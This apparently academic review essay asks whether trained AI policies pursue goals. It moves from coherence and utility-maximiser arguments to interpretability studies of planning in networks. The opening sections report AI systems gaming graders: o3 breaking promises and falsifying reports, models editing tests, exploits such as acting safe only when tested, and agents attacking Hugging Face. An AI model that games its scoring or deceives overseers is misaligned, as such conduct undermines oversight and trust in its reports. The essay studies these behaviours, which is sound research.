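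They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a run of reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. Over 14 sets of programming tasks, behaviour followed the grader more in the late version than in the early one, whether the grader was paired with the user, the leadership or a fictional European law. This rise was clear in two of the four main sets and mixed in the other two. Pairs that didn't include the grader showed little change.

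In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

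In each condition, the leadership supposedly wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so being told that the grader rewards finishing hardly affected it. Its behaviour did change when it was told that the grader rewards honesty. Results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

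The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On one coding feature, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The fictional documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

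All this is evidence that the models are sensitive to how they are scored. The sensitivity is more than a local habit, because their behaviour changed with a new belief even though nobody had rewarded the new behaviour. But it doesn't establish a stable goal. The researchers count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim, and they mostly used short tasks, which reveal little about what a model would pursue over months. They also studied only one run of one model family in this way. Even the early version had been through some reinforcement learning, so the o3 results show a trend within that stage but include no figure for a model trained only by imitation.

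Other observations support this. In tests designed to prompt writing about graders, the early and late versions of o3 did so in about 30% of their recorded attempts. In one hand-picked example, a user asked for an odd number, a stray note suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation was contributing to the model's success in training.

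In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated why OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) describes much of the agents' effort as aimed at the program that scored them. This is consistent with the agents being sensitive to scoring, but a single incident can't show whether they had a goal that would outlast the evaluation.

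### Learning to exploit a flawed test

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, examines the role of the training environment using four "vulnerability games", each with a loophole that the instructions don't mention. In one, a model could score well by appearing safe only when the situation looked like a test. In the other three, it could do so by copying text to satisfy an automatic quality measure, overstating how correct it was, or altering an exposed field that held its score.

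Language models often found these loopholes through reinforcement learning without being told to look for them. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer who tracked only that performance would not have noticed.

The exploits carried over to other games in limited ways. A model with a stable goal of getting a high score should use whatever loophole it finds, so the limited transfer looks more like the result of local habits, some of them related. This is less alarming than the o3 result, but the two are compatible. Training could produce separate tricks at first and a general interest in the grader later, or it could produce the tricks in some models and the general interest in others.

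The paper also reports that the exploits spread from a capable model to others trained on its outputs. Imitation can therefore pass on behaviour that began in reinforcement learning, which matters because new models now learn partly from text that older models wrote. In several cases, the exploits were harder to remove from a model that had found them through reinforcement learning than from one that had copied them.

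## Whether "describable as a utility maximiser" says anything

According to premise 2, a competent policy acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. That description can support premise 3, that the policy has an implicit goal, only if some policies do not fit it. In a 2018 essay, Rohin Shah argued that every policy, however aimless, maximises some utility function.

### Shah's construction

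Let a history be everything a policy has observed and done up to some moment. Shah defines a utility function that takes the history h and the next action a:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns a point at every step and no other policy can do better, so it maximises U perfectly.

The courier with the two-line table is stuck in room B, where it has pushed five times at the shut door to D. Its table specifies another push, so U gives one point to a sixth push and none to any other action. A thousand pushes earn a thousand points. The planning courier delivers the parcel by going back through A and C, but it earns nothing for any of those three moves.

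The formula needs a small repair if a run can end early. Suppose the courier's battery will die after ten more pushes, but there is a charger in A. Pushing on earns ten points. Going to A loses one point, but the courier can then earn points by following the table again for as long as the fresh battery lasts, so pushing on is no longer optimal. A commenter who had co-written a paper with a similar construction fixed this by awarding nothing for the rest of the run once the courier departs from its policy. Another commenter called the result the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

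The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows any policy to be described as a utility maximiser, because it leaves open what counts as an outcome, and an outcome can be a whole history. In a fully predictable world, most of the theorem's axioms impose no constraint, since they concern gambles. Only the ban on preference cycles still applies, and a policy that produces one history satisfies it because we can describe the policy as ranking that history first.

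Shah sees the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, but if an agent's choices contain no cycles, a ranking of the ten outcomes describes every choice. There are infinitely many gambles over those outcomes, and the theorem shows that ten numbers are still enough. But those numbers can be anything, because the theorem restricts how an agent weighs gambles and not which outcomes it ranks highly, and the danger from an AI system depends mostly on the latter.

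His other example is a robot whose motors follow a random number generator, so it just twitches. It won't protect its power supply, as a robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might. If it breaks down, the utility function that fits its behaviour is one that gives a point for breaking down at that moment. Nobody can use such a function to predict what the robot will do, because writing it down requires already knowing what the robot does.

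Shah still thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and he worries about them, but his reasons don't come from the theorem. He would also expect a system with an explicit utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because people can only write down fairly simple functions.

### Utility over states of the world

Many readers replied that nobody had such strange utility functions in mind. An agent that pays to go from A to B to C and back to A is rational if its utility function ranks B highest at the first step, C at the second and A at the third. People who call that agent irrational must be assuming a narrower kind of preference than preferences over whole histories.

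The obvious restriction is to let utility depend only on the state of the world, such as which room the courier is in. *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) shows that the claim then has some content, in a setting where the world is predictable, the agent sees everything relevant, and only the final state has any value. Some policies are then optimal only if every final state is equally good. For example, if an agent could reach any state but always stays where it is, its policy is optimal only if its present state is at least as good as all the others. Since this holds wherever it starts, all the states must be equally good.

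The stuck courier illustrates the restriction. Suppose only its final room matters, it has time for at least three moves, and it stays put when a door is shut or its table has no entry. With the door between B and D shut, it ends in B if it starts in A or B, in C if it starts in C, and in D if it starts in D. It could have reached any room from any other, so its behaviour is optimal only if B, C and D are equally good and at least as good as A. For example, the behaviour fits the odd goal of ending in any room except A, with a utility function that gives one point to each of the other rooms.

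Now suppose that door is open and the one between A and B is shut. A courier that starts in A pushes at the shut door and stays in A, although it could have left through C. A must therefore be at least as good as the other rooms, which makes all four equal. No utility function that ranks some final rooms above others fits the courier's behaviour in both situations. The restricted claim can therefore be false, and it becomes harder to satisfy as the situations become more varied.

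According to the post, coherence is a nontrivial property when an agent acts now to influence something distant. If we can also reward the earlier steps however we like, every policy is again optimal for some reward function. The result extends to agents that are only approximately optimal, but the proof fails if the agent can't see the whole state, and most real systems can't.

Restricting utility to states requires two assumptions. The first is that somebody has chosen a sensible description of the state. Shah doubts that the restriction helps unless the description is coarse and covers only features that people care about. If each push leaves a dent in the door, a utility function over detailed final states can assign higher utility to more dents, and the stuck courier again counts as a utility maximiser.

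The other assumption is that the policy has preferences about later states, as opposed to how it acts. Shah sees no reason to assume this. One reviewer of his essay reads the coherence arguments as saying that if an agent is goal-directed, then maximising expected utility is the right mathematics for it. On that reading, the arguments can't show that a trained policy is goal-directed, because they assume it.

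In a 2026 comment, Yudkowsky replied that reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes would eliminate a strong preference for histories full of circles, because it penalises routes that run in circles. He cited the July attack on Hugging Face as an example, arguing that agents with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to break out of their test environment.

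This is a good reason to expect some trained policies to care about outcomes. But the argument depends on what developers reward, so it supports the view that goal pursuit depends on the kind of training, and it has little bearing on a policy that learned by imitation. Another commenter made the same point by separating the claim that outcomes matter to the agent from the claim that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will be dangerous. The commenter expected the first claim to hold for powerful AI, but wanted people to argue for it openly.

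The commenter imagined a classroom of teenagers playing a stock-market game. They don't care how much pretend money they end up with and only want prices to briefly match their favourite numbers, such as 67. Such a market would be full of easy profits that nobody takes. A critic answered that these players would soon run out of money and leave the market to those who trade coherently. That is probably right if some of the players want money, but that again depends on the players.

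### A description shorter than the policy

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's logic but proposes a different test. He calls a system goal-directed if modelling it as a maximiser is the best way to predict it.

The "best" way to predict a system could be the one that takes the least effort. Most people could predict a chess program more easily by considering what they would play if they wanted to win than by working through its code on paper. The best way could also be the shortest program that makes the prediction. For the twitching robot, a program that prints "twitch" over and over would be shorter than one that models the world and picks whichever action maximises Shah's utility function, and the longer program would be no more accurate.

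This test deals with Shah's construction because the function contains a complete copy of the policy. A description of the policy as maximising that function has to include both the copy and the machinery for maximising, so it is always longer than the policy alone. A real goal can make the description shorter. If a courier in a 100-room building has a perfect lookup table, we can replace the table's 10,000 entries with a map, a search routine and the words "it takes the shortest route to its destination". The courier therefore counts as goal-directed on this test, even though it only looks up answers.

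The extra assumption is a standard for measuring either the length of a program or the effort of predicting with it. Program length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes a comparison by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for a huge policy but could reverse the result for a two-line table. Effort depends on who is predicting. Shah objected that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by treating them as if they wanted something, yet these people needn't fear that their laptops will take over the world. One reply was that the definition should include harmless things, since a mouse has goals too, and that the danger is greater when the best model describes a more powerful optimiser.

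Another commenter doubted that the test would be very useful in practice. To find out whether a proposed AI system is best modelled as a maximiser, we would have to work out what it does and compare that with what various maximisers would do. By then we could probably tell directly whether it would deceive us.

Fernandez also expects most systems more intelligent than us to pass the test. This is close to what premise 2 requires, but he leaves the argument for it to another post.

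### A description that survives changed conditions

One can also fix the utility function in one set of conditions and test it in others. The claim that the two-line courier "is trying to reach D" fails this test as soon as a door shuts. Shah agreed that calling something a maximiser has content if we know what it would do in circumstances that didn't arise. He didn't think this changed his main point, that the theorem alone can't establish that AI is dangerous.

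Of the three restrictions, this one fits the safety question best, because people mostly want to know what a system will do in conditions they haven't tried. Applying it requires choosing which changes count, since almost any policy passes if the changes are small and fails if they are strange enough. It also requires assumptions about what the policy knows and can do. A planner that can't sense shut doors will push at one just as the table courier does, even though its goal hasn't changed.

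### Thornley's objection

Shah objects that the theorem's conclusion is too weak. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem supports the usual claim, which is that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its choices maximise expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

He goes through the results that people cite. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the similar theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey connect axioms to utility functions and don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that certain agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns both dominated strategies and expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

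Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this gap. Thornley points out that they rely on substantive assumptions, and focuses on completeness, the axiom that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Completeness is especially important because the arguments for the other axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* assume it.

Suppose a purchasing agent chooses among three ways to send a parcel:

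- A+: fast delivery for $9
- A: the same fast delivery for $10
- B: slow, careful delivery for $9

The agent prefers A+ to A because A+ is a dollar cheaper. It has no preference between B and either of the fast options, but it isn't indifferent either, since taking a dollar off the fast delivery doesn't make the agent prefer it to B. The agent starts with A+. A trader offers to swap it for B, and then to swap B for A. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, but if it accepts both, it ends up with the same fast delivery for a dollar more.

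The agent may make both swaps, but it doesn't have to. Suppose it follows the rule "never choose an option that is worse than one I have already turned down". It can still swap A+ for B. When the trader then offers A, the agent refuses and keeps B, because A is worse than the A+ it gave up. The rule prevents the agent from ending up with something worse than an option it passed up, so the pump fails.

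The rule never requires the agent to choose against its preferences, provided that the agent knows what offers are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z). Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule could force a choice against its preferences only if it excluded Y for being worse than X, and Z was worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, both options were worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept X.

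So an agent can avoid such losses without having complete preferences, and an agent with incomplete preferences isn't an expected utility maximiser. Trained policies may not follow such a rule, though. Following it takes memory and foresight, and training that penalised the loss of a dollar might instead produce a policy that always picks the fast delivery. Thornley only has to show that an agent could follow the rule, since he is disputing a claim that incomplete preferences lead to losses.

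The 2024 post on the toy theorem answers objections of this type by arguing that coherence concerns revealed preferences, meaning what a system chooses, and that a system usually has these whatever other preferences we attribute to it. For instance, an agent that always chose B over both fast options would look exactly like one that preferred B. The post adds that coherence doesn't depend on swindlers, because the post's proof involves no trades.

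However, this reply doesn't restore the original claim for Thornley's agent. Suppose the agent sometimes swaps A+ for B and sometimes keeps it. If utility depends only on the delivery it ends up with, A+ and B must be equally good. When it has never been offered A+, it may sometimes choose A and sometimes B, so those two must be equal as well. All three then have the same utility, which doesn't explain why the agent never takes A when A+ is available. Its revealed preferences are inconsistent, but it has lost nothing by its own standards. A utility function will fit if utility can also depend on what the agent has turned down, but this allows the kind of freedom that made Shah's construction possible.

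In a piece for AI Impacts, Grace argues that inconsistency creates pressure to correct it. Thornley's objection applies less to this argument, because Grace claims a tendency and doesn't need a theorem to guarantee it. But Thornley's rule prevents the losses from one kind of inconsistency, which removes the reason to correct it.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Two groups have tried to turn "best predicted as a maximiser" into a number. Both start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to something when doing so helps us predict it.

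Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A "device" is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. An "agent" is something that acts, perhaps with some mistakes, to maximise one of a list of utility functions. Each kind of explanation gives the observed behaviour a probability, averaged over all the devices or all the agents under consideration. If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

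P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo is best described as an agent, even when it plays without tree search, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than the vast list of numbers needed to describe it as a device.

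They tested the method on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were an agent's possible goals. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in front of it, which still allows more than 100 trillion rules. In the table, a lower number means a better explanation, and each point lower makes the behaviour about 2.7 times as probable under that explanation.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Verdict |
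|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92% likely) |

For the straight path, the gap of 6.85 points makes "agent" about 940 times as likely as "device". The system that appeared to switch goals counts as an agent only because, for that path, the researchers allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. Without that allowance, its agent score was 92.1, and it would have been classified as a device.

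A system that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues say that a simple reaction explains this behaviour better than a desire to avoid walls. But the test couldn't have favoured the second explanation, because avoiding walls wasn't on its list of goals. They call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and on which devices and goals the observer considers.

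### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a utility function predicts a policy's decisions than random guessing does. They first need to say how something with that utility function would behave if it were less than perfect. For each level of performance, they take the most random policy that achieves it. When there is a single decision, the probability that such a policy chooses d in situation s is

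π_β(d | s) = exp(β × Q(d, s)) / (the sum of exp(β × Q(d′, s)) over all the options d′),

where Q(d, s) is the expected utility of choosing d in s. If β is 0, the choice is random, and as β grows, the best option becomes almost certain. The measure, which they abbreviate to MEG, uses whichever β predicts the real policy π best:

MEG(π) = the maximum over β of the average, under π, of [log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)],

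where n is the number of options. For a series of decisions, the terms are added up.

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best β is log 2, at which π_β also chooses the cheese 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, the average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0 for a mouse that moved at random and 0.69 for one that always found the cheese. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because β can be negative and such consistency is unlikely to be an accident.

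Multiplying all the utilities by ten leaves the score unchanged, and a policy scores zero for anything it can't influence. When the utility function is unknown, one can search a class of functions for the one that gives the highest score.

Shah's construction matters here because the score depends on which class of utility functions is searched. If the class includes functions of the policy's own actions, every policy that never acts randomly gets the maximum score. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. They avoid the problem by measuring goals over other variables, such as states, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. These are the first two restrictions again, applied to a measurement.

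They tried the measure in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square beside a cliff while the wind sometimes blows it off course. As they made the agent choose randomly more often, its score on the measure fell towards zero. The score for the true goal also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge, although the agents were still optimal. This is because more policies do well on an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming at it. But the score stayed high when they searched for the best-fitting utility function instead of using the true goal, because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to have a narrower goal.

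The measure describes a policy only under the conditions tested. While every door is open, the planner and the two-line courier make the same moves and get the same score for reaching D. Only tests with shut doors would distinguish them. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that studying how behaviour responds to interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that merely coincide with them. They also warn that the calculations may be too demanding for large systems.

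### Whether such a measurement is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their examples concern goals that a system can't affect. In a maze without cheese, for instance, wandering looks the same as searching for cheese. This seems a minor problem, because every policy then scores zero, and MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score only as a lack of evidence for a goal.

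Their point about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. A courier that goes to D may be trying to reach D or to reach D within ten minutes. Both descriptions fit every journey in a small building, but they predict different behaviour if someone blocked the courier's way when it was late. More varied tests can rule out some candidate goals, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested.

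They also point out that the usual models contain a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To predict either mouse, we need to know what it expects the other to do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but the fit can still be useful. If we can keep predicting a courier's moves as the doors change by assuming it is trying to reach D, we should expect it to get round the next shut door, whether or not the score is objective.

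### Behaviour or structure

All these tests assess goal-directedness by behaviour alone. Adam Shimi defended this approach in a discussion with Richard Ngo. He wanted any two systems with the same behaviour to count as equally goal-directed. He thought looking inside a system was useful only because it might be a more efficient way to predict what the system would do in other situations.

Ngo replied that two generally intelligent systems couldn't behave the same way in every situation without doing basically the same thinking, unless one of them was an infinite lookup table. He thought it misleading to shape everyday concepts around such a case. It would be like telling a rocket engineer that her concept of length is no good because an engine and a door handle would have the same length if they moved at the speed of light.

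He also argued that describing how a system thinks helps to predict its behaviour. The full AlphaGo searches through possible games, while its network for evaluating positions plays well without any search. The two would be hard to tell apart by watching them play, but knowing which is which helps to predict what they will do in positions nobody has seen.

Shimi and Ngo disagreed less than it first seemed. Shimi came to think that Ngo agreed behaviour is what matters, but believed nobody can extract the relevant facts from it without assumptions about how the system thinks. Shimi still disagreed, because he expected that people could learn a lot from behaviour alone, but he thought the case for his view was much less settled than he had assumed.

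The courier example supports both men's views. In the four-room building, the planner and the courier with the 48-line table respond to shut doors the same way, so Shimi would call them equally goal-directed there. But only the planner can use a door added between A and D. Someone who had looked inside both couriers would have expected this difference, but no test with the original four doors could have revealed it.

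## Whether trained networks search for plans inside

Behaviour alone can't show whether premise 1 is true, because a courier with a big enough table makes the same moves as one that searches. So researchers have looked inside trained networks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning only if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

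Evaluation is the hardest condition to check, and a network can meet the other two without it. Suppose a courier has memorised whole routes. In room A it retrieves "B, then D", keeps this in memory and follows it. If someone changes the stored route to "C, then D", the courier goes through C. The stored plan controls the courier's actions, but the courier has never compared two routes. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) use "search" only for generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best.

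Most of the evidence comes from two techniques, probing and intervention. A probe is a small model trained to predict information, such as a future move, from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. So researchers also change the activations and check whether the network's actions change to match.

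### Sokoban agents that learned without a planner

In the game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the game or a planning procedure. The network is recurrent (it feeds its activations back into itself) and runs its three layers three times before each move. It solved more levels when the researchers made it wait before its first move, which suggested planning but didn't establish it.

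Bush and colleagues trained an agent of the same design. For every square, their probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it could hardly compute a solution by itself, and probes given only the board did far worse. The predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

They then designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They altered its activations to represent "never" along the short route and the first step of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so after random alterations of similar size.

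| Layer altered | Walks the long way | Random alteration | Pushes the box the long way | Random alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the agent has plans and follows them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker and consists mainly of examples. In one, the agent first represents a direct route for a box, then replaces it with a longer route because the direct one is impossible.

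Taufeeque and colleagues used harder levels, and their probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes correctly 50 moves in advance. The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs it reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and making it wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The agent had apparently learned in training to walk in circles to gain computing time.

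But they concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. They found no number inside it that represented how good each plan was. The benefit of waiting also didn't depend on how much work a standard search algorithm would need to solve the level.

A year later, some of the same researchers worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). They found that the network keeps several grids of numbers, each the shape of the board and tied to one direction. A high number on a square in a "right" grid means that a box on that square will go right.

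1. The network puts high numbers next to boxes and targets.
2. Learned connections extend these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can take over.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

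In one level with two equally good routes, both were active in the network at first, but within two moves only the slightly stronger one remained active. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. Erasing the memory held in the 59 grids that store paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other grids. The main components also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

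This largely explains why the earlier study found no scores for whole plans. The network grows fragments of several plans at once, which compete wherever they meet, instead of listing complete plans and rating each one. This process fits the earlier definition of search fairly well, since it allows partial plans, although a fragment's "value" is just how strongly the network has marked it.

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that this settles whether learned optimisers that act in an environment exist. They point out that the network's preferences differ from its training reward, which subtracts 0.1 per step, while the numbers along a path don't reflect its length. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent choose a longer one.

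The claim is reasonable about search, because the network wasn't copying a planner and nobody wrote its method of choosing paths. It is harder to say that the network has a goal beyond the current board. It finds the targets in the picture of each level and has learned only one game, so these experiments couldn't show whether it would pursue anything elsewhere.

### Chess in a single pass

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search written by programmers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network has 15 layers and proposes a move after one pass through them, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

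The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook mates on h4. If the network looks ahead, information on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. The researchers tested this by replacing the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square of White's second move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect among unrelated squares averaged 0.55.

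They also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the earlier one's. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of that type, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also identified the player's best second move with 92% accuracy. The version they studied takes only the current board as input, so this information can't come from earlier moves in the game. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses the same version and notes that it performs as well as the original.

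These results show the network looking ahead by one move for each player, in positions chosen to require it. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent doesn't recapture on the square just moved to. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play, so they didn't show that the network compares several lines, which search requires.

Even when look-ahead occurs, it may not determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails or is overridden. It concludes that learned priors override look-ahead. A researcher who found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed it determined the network's moves would therefore predict the wrong move in these positions.

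Strong chess without a programmed search is also the best-known counterexample to the idea that competence requires search. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to predict a conventional engine's evaluations, and Jenner and colleagues describe networks as arguably approaching grandmaster level. The engine produced those evaluations by searching, so the training data already contained the results of a great deal of search. A network can therefore play very well without running a long search at each move, but it may still do some search internally, since the network in the chess engine Leela appears to look ahead within a single pass.

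### Optimisation and planning in language models

Transformers can learn a pattern from examples in their prompt without changing their weights. Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, and the task is to find the number that goes with 4. One method is to start with a multiplier of 0 and repeatedly adjust it to reduce the error on the examples. With a suitable step size, the multiplier goes from 0 to 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and so on towards 3, and the predicted answer approaches 12.

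In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues argued that trained transformers do something like iterative optimisation internally, with each layer adjusting an estimate to reduce an error. If so, they contain a learned optimiser in one sense. But Taufeeque and colleagues object that this isn't agentic behaviour. The procedure optimises an estimate without considering actions or predicting their effects.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported something closer to planning in 2025, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word.

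So the model can choose a word several words ahead and write towards it. This fits Dai's argument about imitation, because people who write couplets often choose the rhyme first. But the plan covers only one line, and Taufeeque and colleagues note that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt studied. Language models can also search by proposing, rejecting and revising a plan in their written reasoning, so people can read part of that search.

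### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes to find out whether a model's inner workings match its apparent goal. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, moved through grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, ranging from open floors to mazes without loops. The model received the whole grid as text, with its position and the goal marked, and chose one step at a time after brief reasoning. For each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, the researchers made ten grids and ran ten attempts on each.

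The model's moves were less accurate on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a directional bias such as favouring moves to the right.

Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short paths, one containing a useless key, it picked up the key in 67% of attempts and succeeded in 71%, compared with 76% without a key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Nobody asked it to collect keys, so this behaviour resembles an implicit goal, but an association that sometimes interferes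 with the task would have the same effect.

Researchers trained probes to recover the model's representation of the grid from activations at the end of the prompt, before the reasoning began. The best probe classified about 70% of squares correctly, and up to 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe on grids of that size. The recovered map was blurred and showed walls poorly, but it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average.

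A wrong move might therefore be sensible given an inaccurate map. The researchers worked out the best moves on each recovered map and compared them with the model's moves.

| Wall density | Moves that were optimal on the real grid | Moves that were optimal on the recovered map | Share of mistakes that were optimal on the recovered map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100% | 94.6% | no mistakes |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
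| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 57.9% of the model's mistakes made sense on the recovered map. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures come from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but some wrong moves will fit a wrong map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fit the real grid slightly better than they fit the recovered one.

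Another set of probes predicted up to ten future moves at once. The best probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%. Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline because people and models walking down a corridor usually repeat their last move. The model seems to have a rough plan before the reasoning, which then shifts it towards its next step. The map also became harder to recover after the reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%.

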